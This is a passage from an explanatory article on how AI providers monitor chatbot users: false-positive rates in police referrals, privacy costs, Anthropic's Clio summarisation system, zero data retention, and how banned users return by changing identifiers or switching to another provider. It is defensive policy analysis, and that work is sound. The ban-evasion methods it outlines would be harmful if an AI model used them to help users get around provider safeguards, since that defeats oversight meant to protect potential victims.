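A much lower threshold would cause many innocent people to be reported to police, because planned attacks are far rarer than ordinary abuse. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1 billion users are planning an attack, and that the provider's software and reviewers identify 90 of them and wrongly report one innocent user in 100,000. Police would receive 90 correct reports and about 10,000 about innocent people, so fewer than one report in 100 would concern a real plan.

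Those figures are invented, and someone wrongly flagged as planning an attack could still need help that a police visit brings to light. A false alarm could also bring armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story. People with violent thoughts may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to lead to a police visit, and some of them may have nobody else to tell. But a provider has far fewer cases to consider if it looks only at users it has already banned over alarming conversations, so it can spend longer on each one.

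The provider also has options between staying silent and calling the police, such as having a specialist read the account's full history or showing the user a crisis line. When someone seems dangerous, a ban on its own may be one of the worse choices, because it stops the provider from seeing what they are planning without limiting what they can do offline.

OpenAI reports on its transparency page that it received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but not how many cases it referred to police on its own initiative. Without that number and what police found, outsiders can't tell whether the company's new referral criteria are too strict or too loose.

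### The privacy cost

Monitoring means that software scans everyone's conversations and staff read some of them. In the hypothetical example of 1 million accounts, reviewers would read the private messages of nearly 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Some of these people would be discussing an assault they had suffered or an illness they had told nobody else about.

Others can also obtain stored conversations. Governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other information, such as account details. Anthropic says a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but that request alone does not oblige it to hand anything over.

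A provider can learn about some kinds of misuse without staff reading individual chats. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, then the software groups similar summaries and discards groups that cover too few people. Analysts see a description of each remaining group. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam, though each conversation looked harmless on its own.

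Clio is good at finding behavior shared by many accounts, but because it deliberately hides small groups, it is poor at finding one person with an unusual plan. To ban the spammers, Anthropic also had to link the group back to particular accounts. Privacy-preserving analysis reduces how much staff read, but someone still has to look at an identifiable user before enforcement.

Business customers may send a provider medical records or trade secrets, so they can get stronger privacy protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some of them "zero data retention", under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Classifiers can still block a request during processing, but investigators have no history to read later.

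A provider may also know little about the people who use apps that other companies build on its model. If a tutoring company builds its app on Claude, Anthropic's customer is the tutoring company. One account may send questions from thousands of pupils, and banning it would cut off all of them. Anthropic says it uses hash matching on its own products, so its reports to NCMEC may reveal little about abuse through apps that other companies run.

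### Banned users who return

To keep banned users from returning, providers can compare a new account's payment card, phone number, device and internet address with those of banned accounts. A determined user can change most of these. Stricter matching stops more banned users, but it also blocks more innocent people, such as relatives who share a computer with a banned user.

Van Rootselaar's second account suggests how hard this is. The name the police released seems to have been enough to find the account afterwards, but names are a poor way to block people in advance because many people share the same name and a free account may not require a real one.

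Banned users can also switch to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write video prompts, apparently for other models. Each provider sees only part of such a campaign. Companies could share lists of banned users, but then one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of several services.

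### What the accepted policy still contributes

The usage policy a user clicked to accept plays a modest role by giving the provider a contractual ground for closing an account without proving a crime. OpenAI could ban Van Rootselaar in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violence, although it did not believe she had an imminent plan. Reviewers also need a written standard to treat similar users alike, and banned users need one to argue that they did nothing wrong. The policy does not determine when the provider should involve the police, since breaking a company's rules is often legal.

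The policy also gives notice of what it forbids, but experiments on reading terms suggest that few users will have seen it. A warning after a first violation is likely to work better because it arrives just after the act, names the broken rule and shows the user that someone noticed. A careless user may then stop, and one who continues will find it harder to plead ignorance in an appeal.
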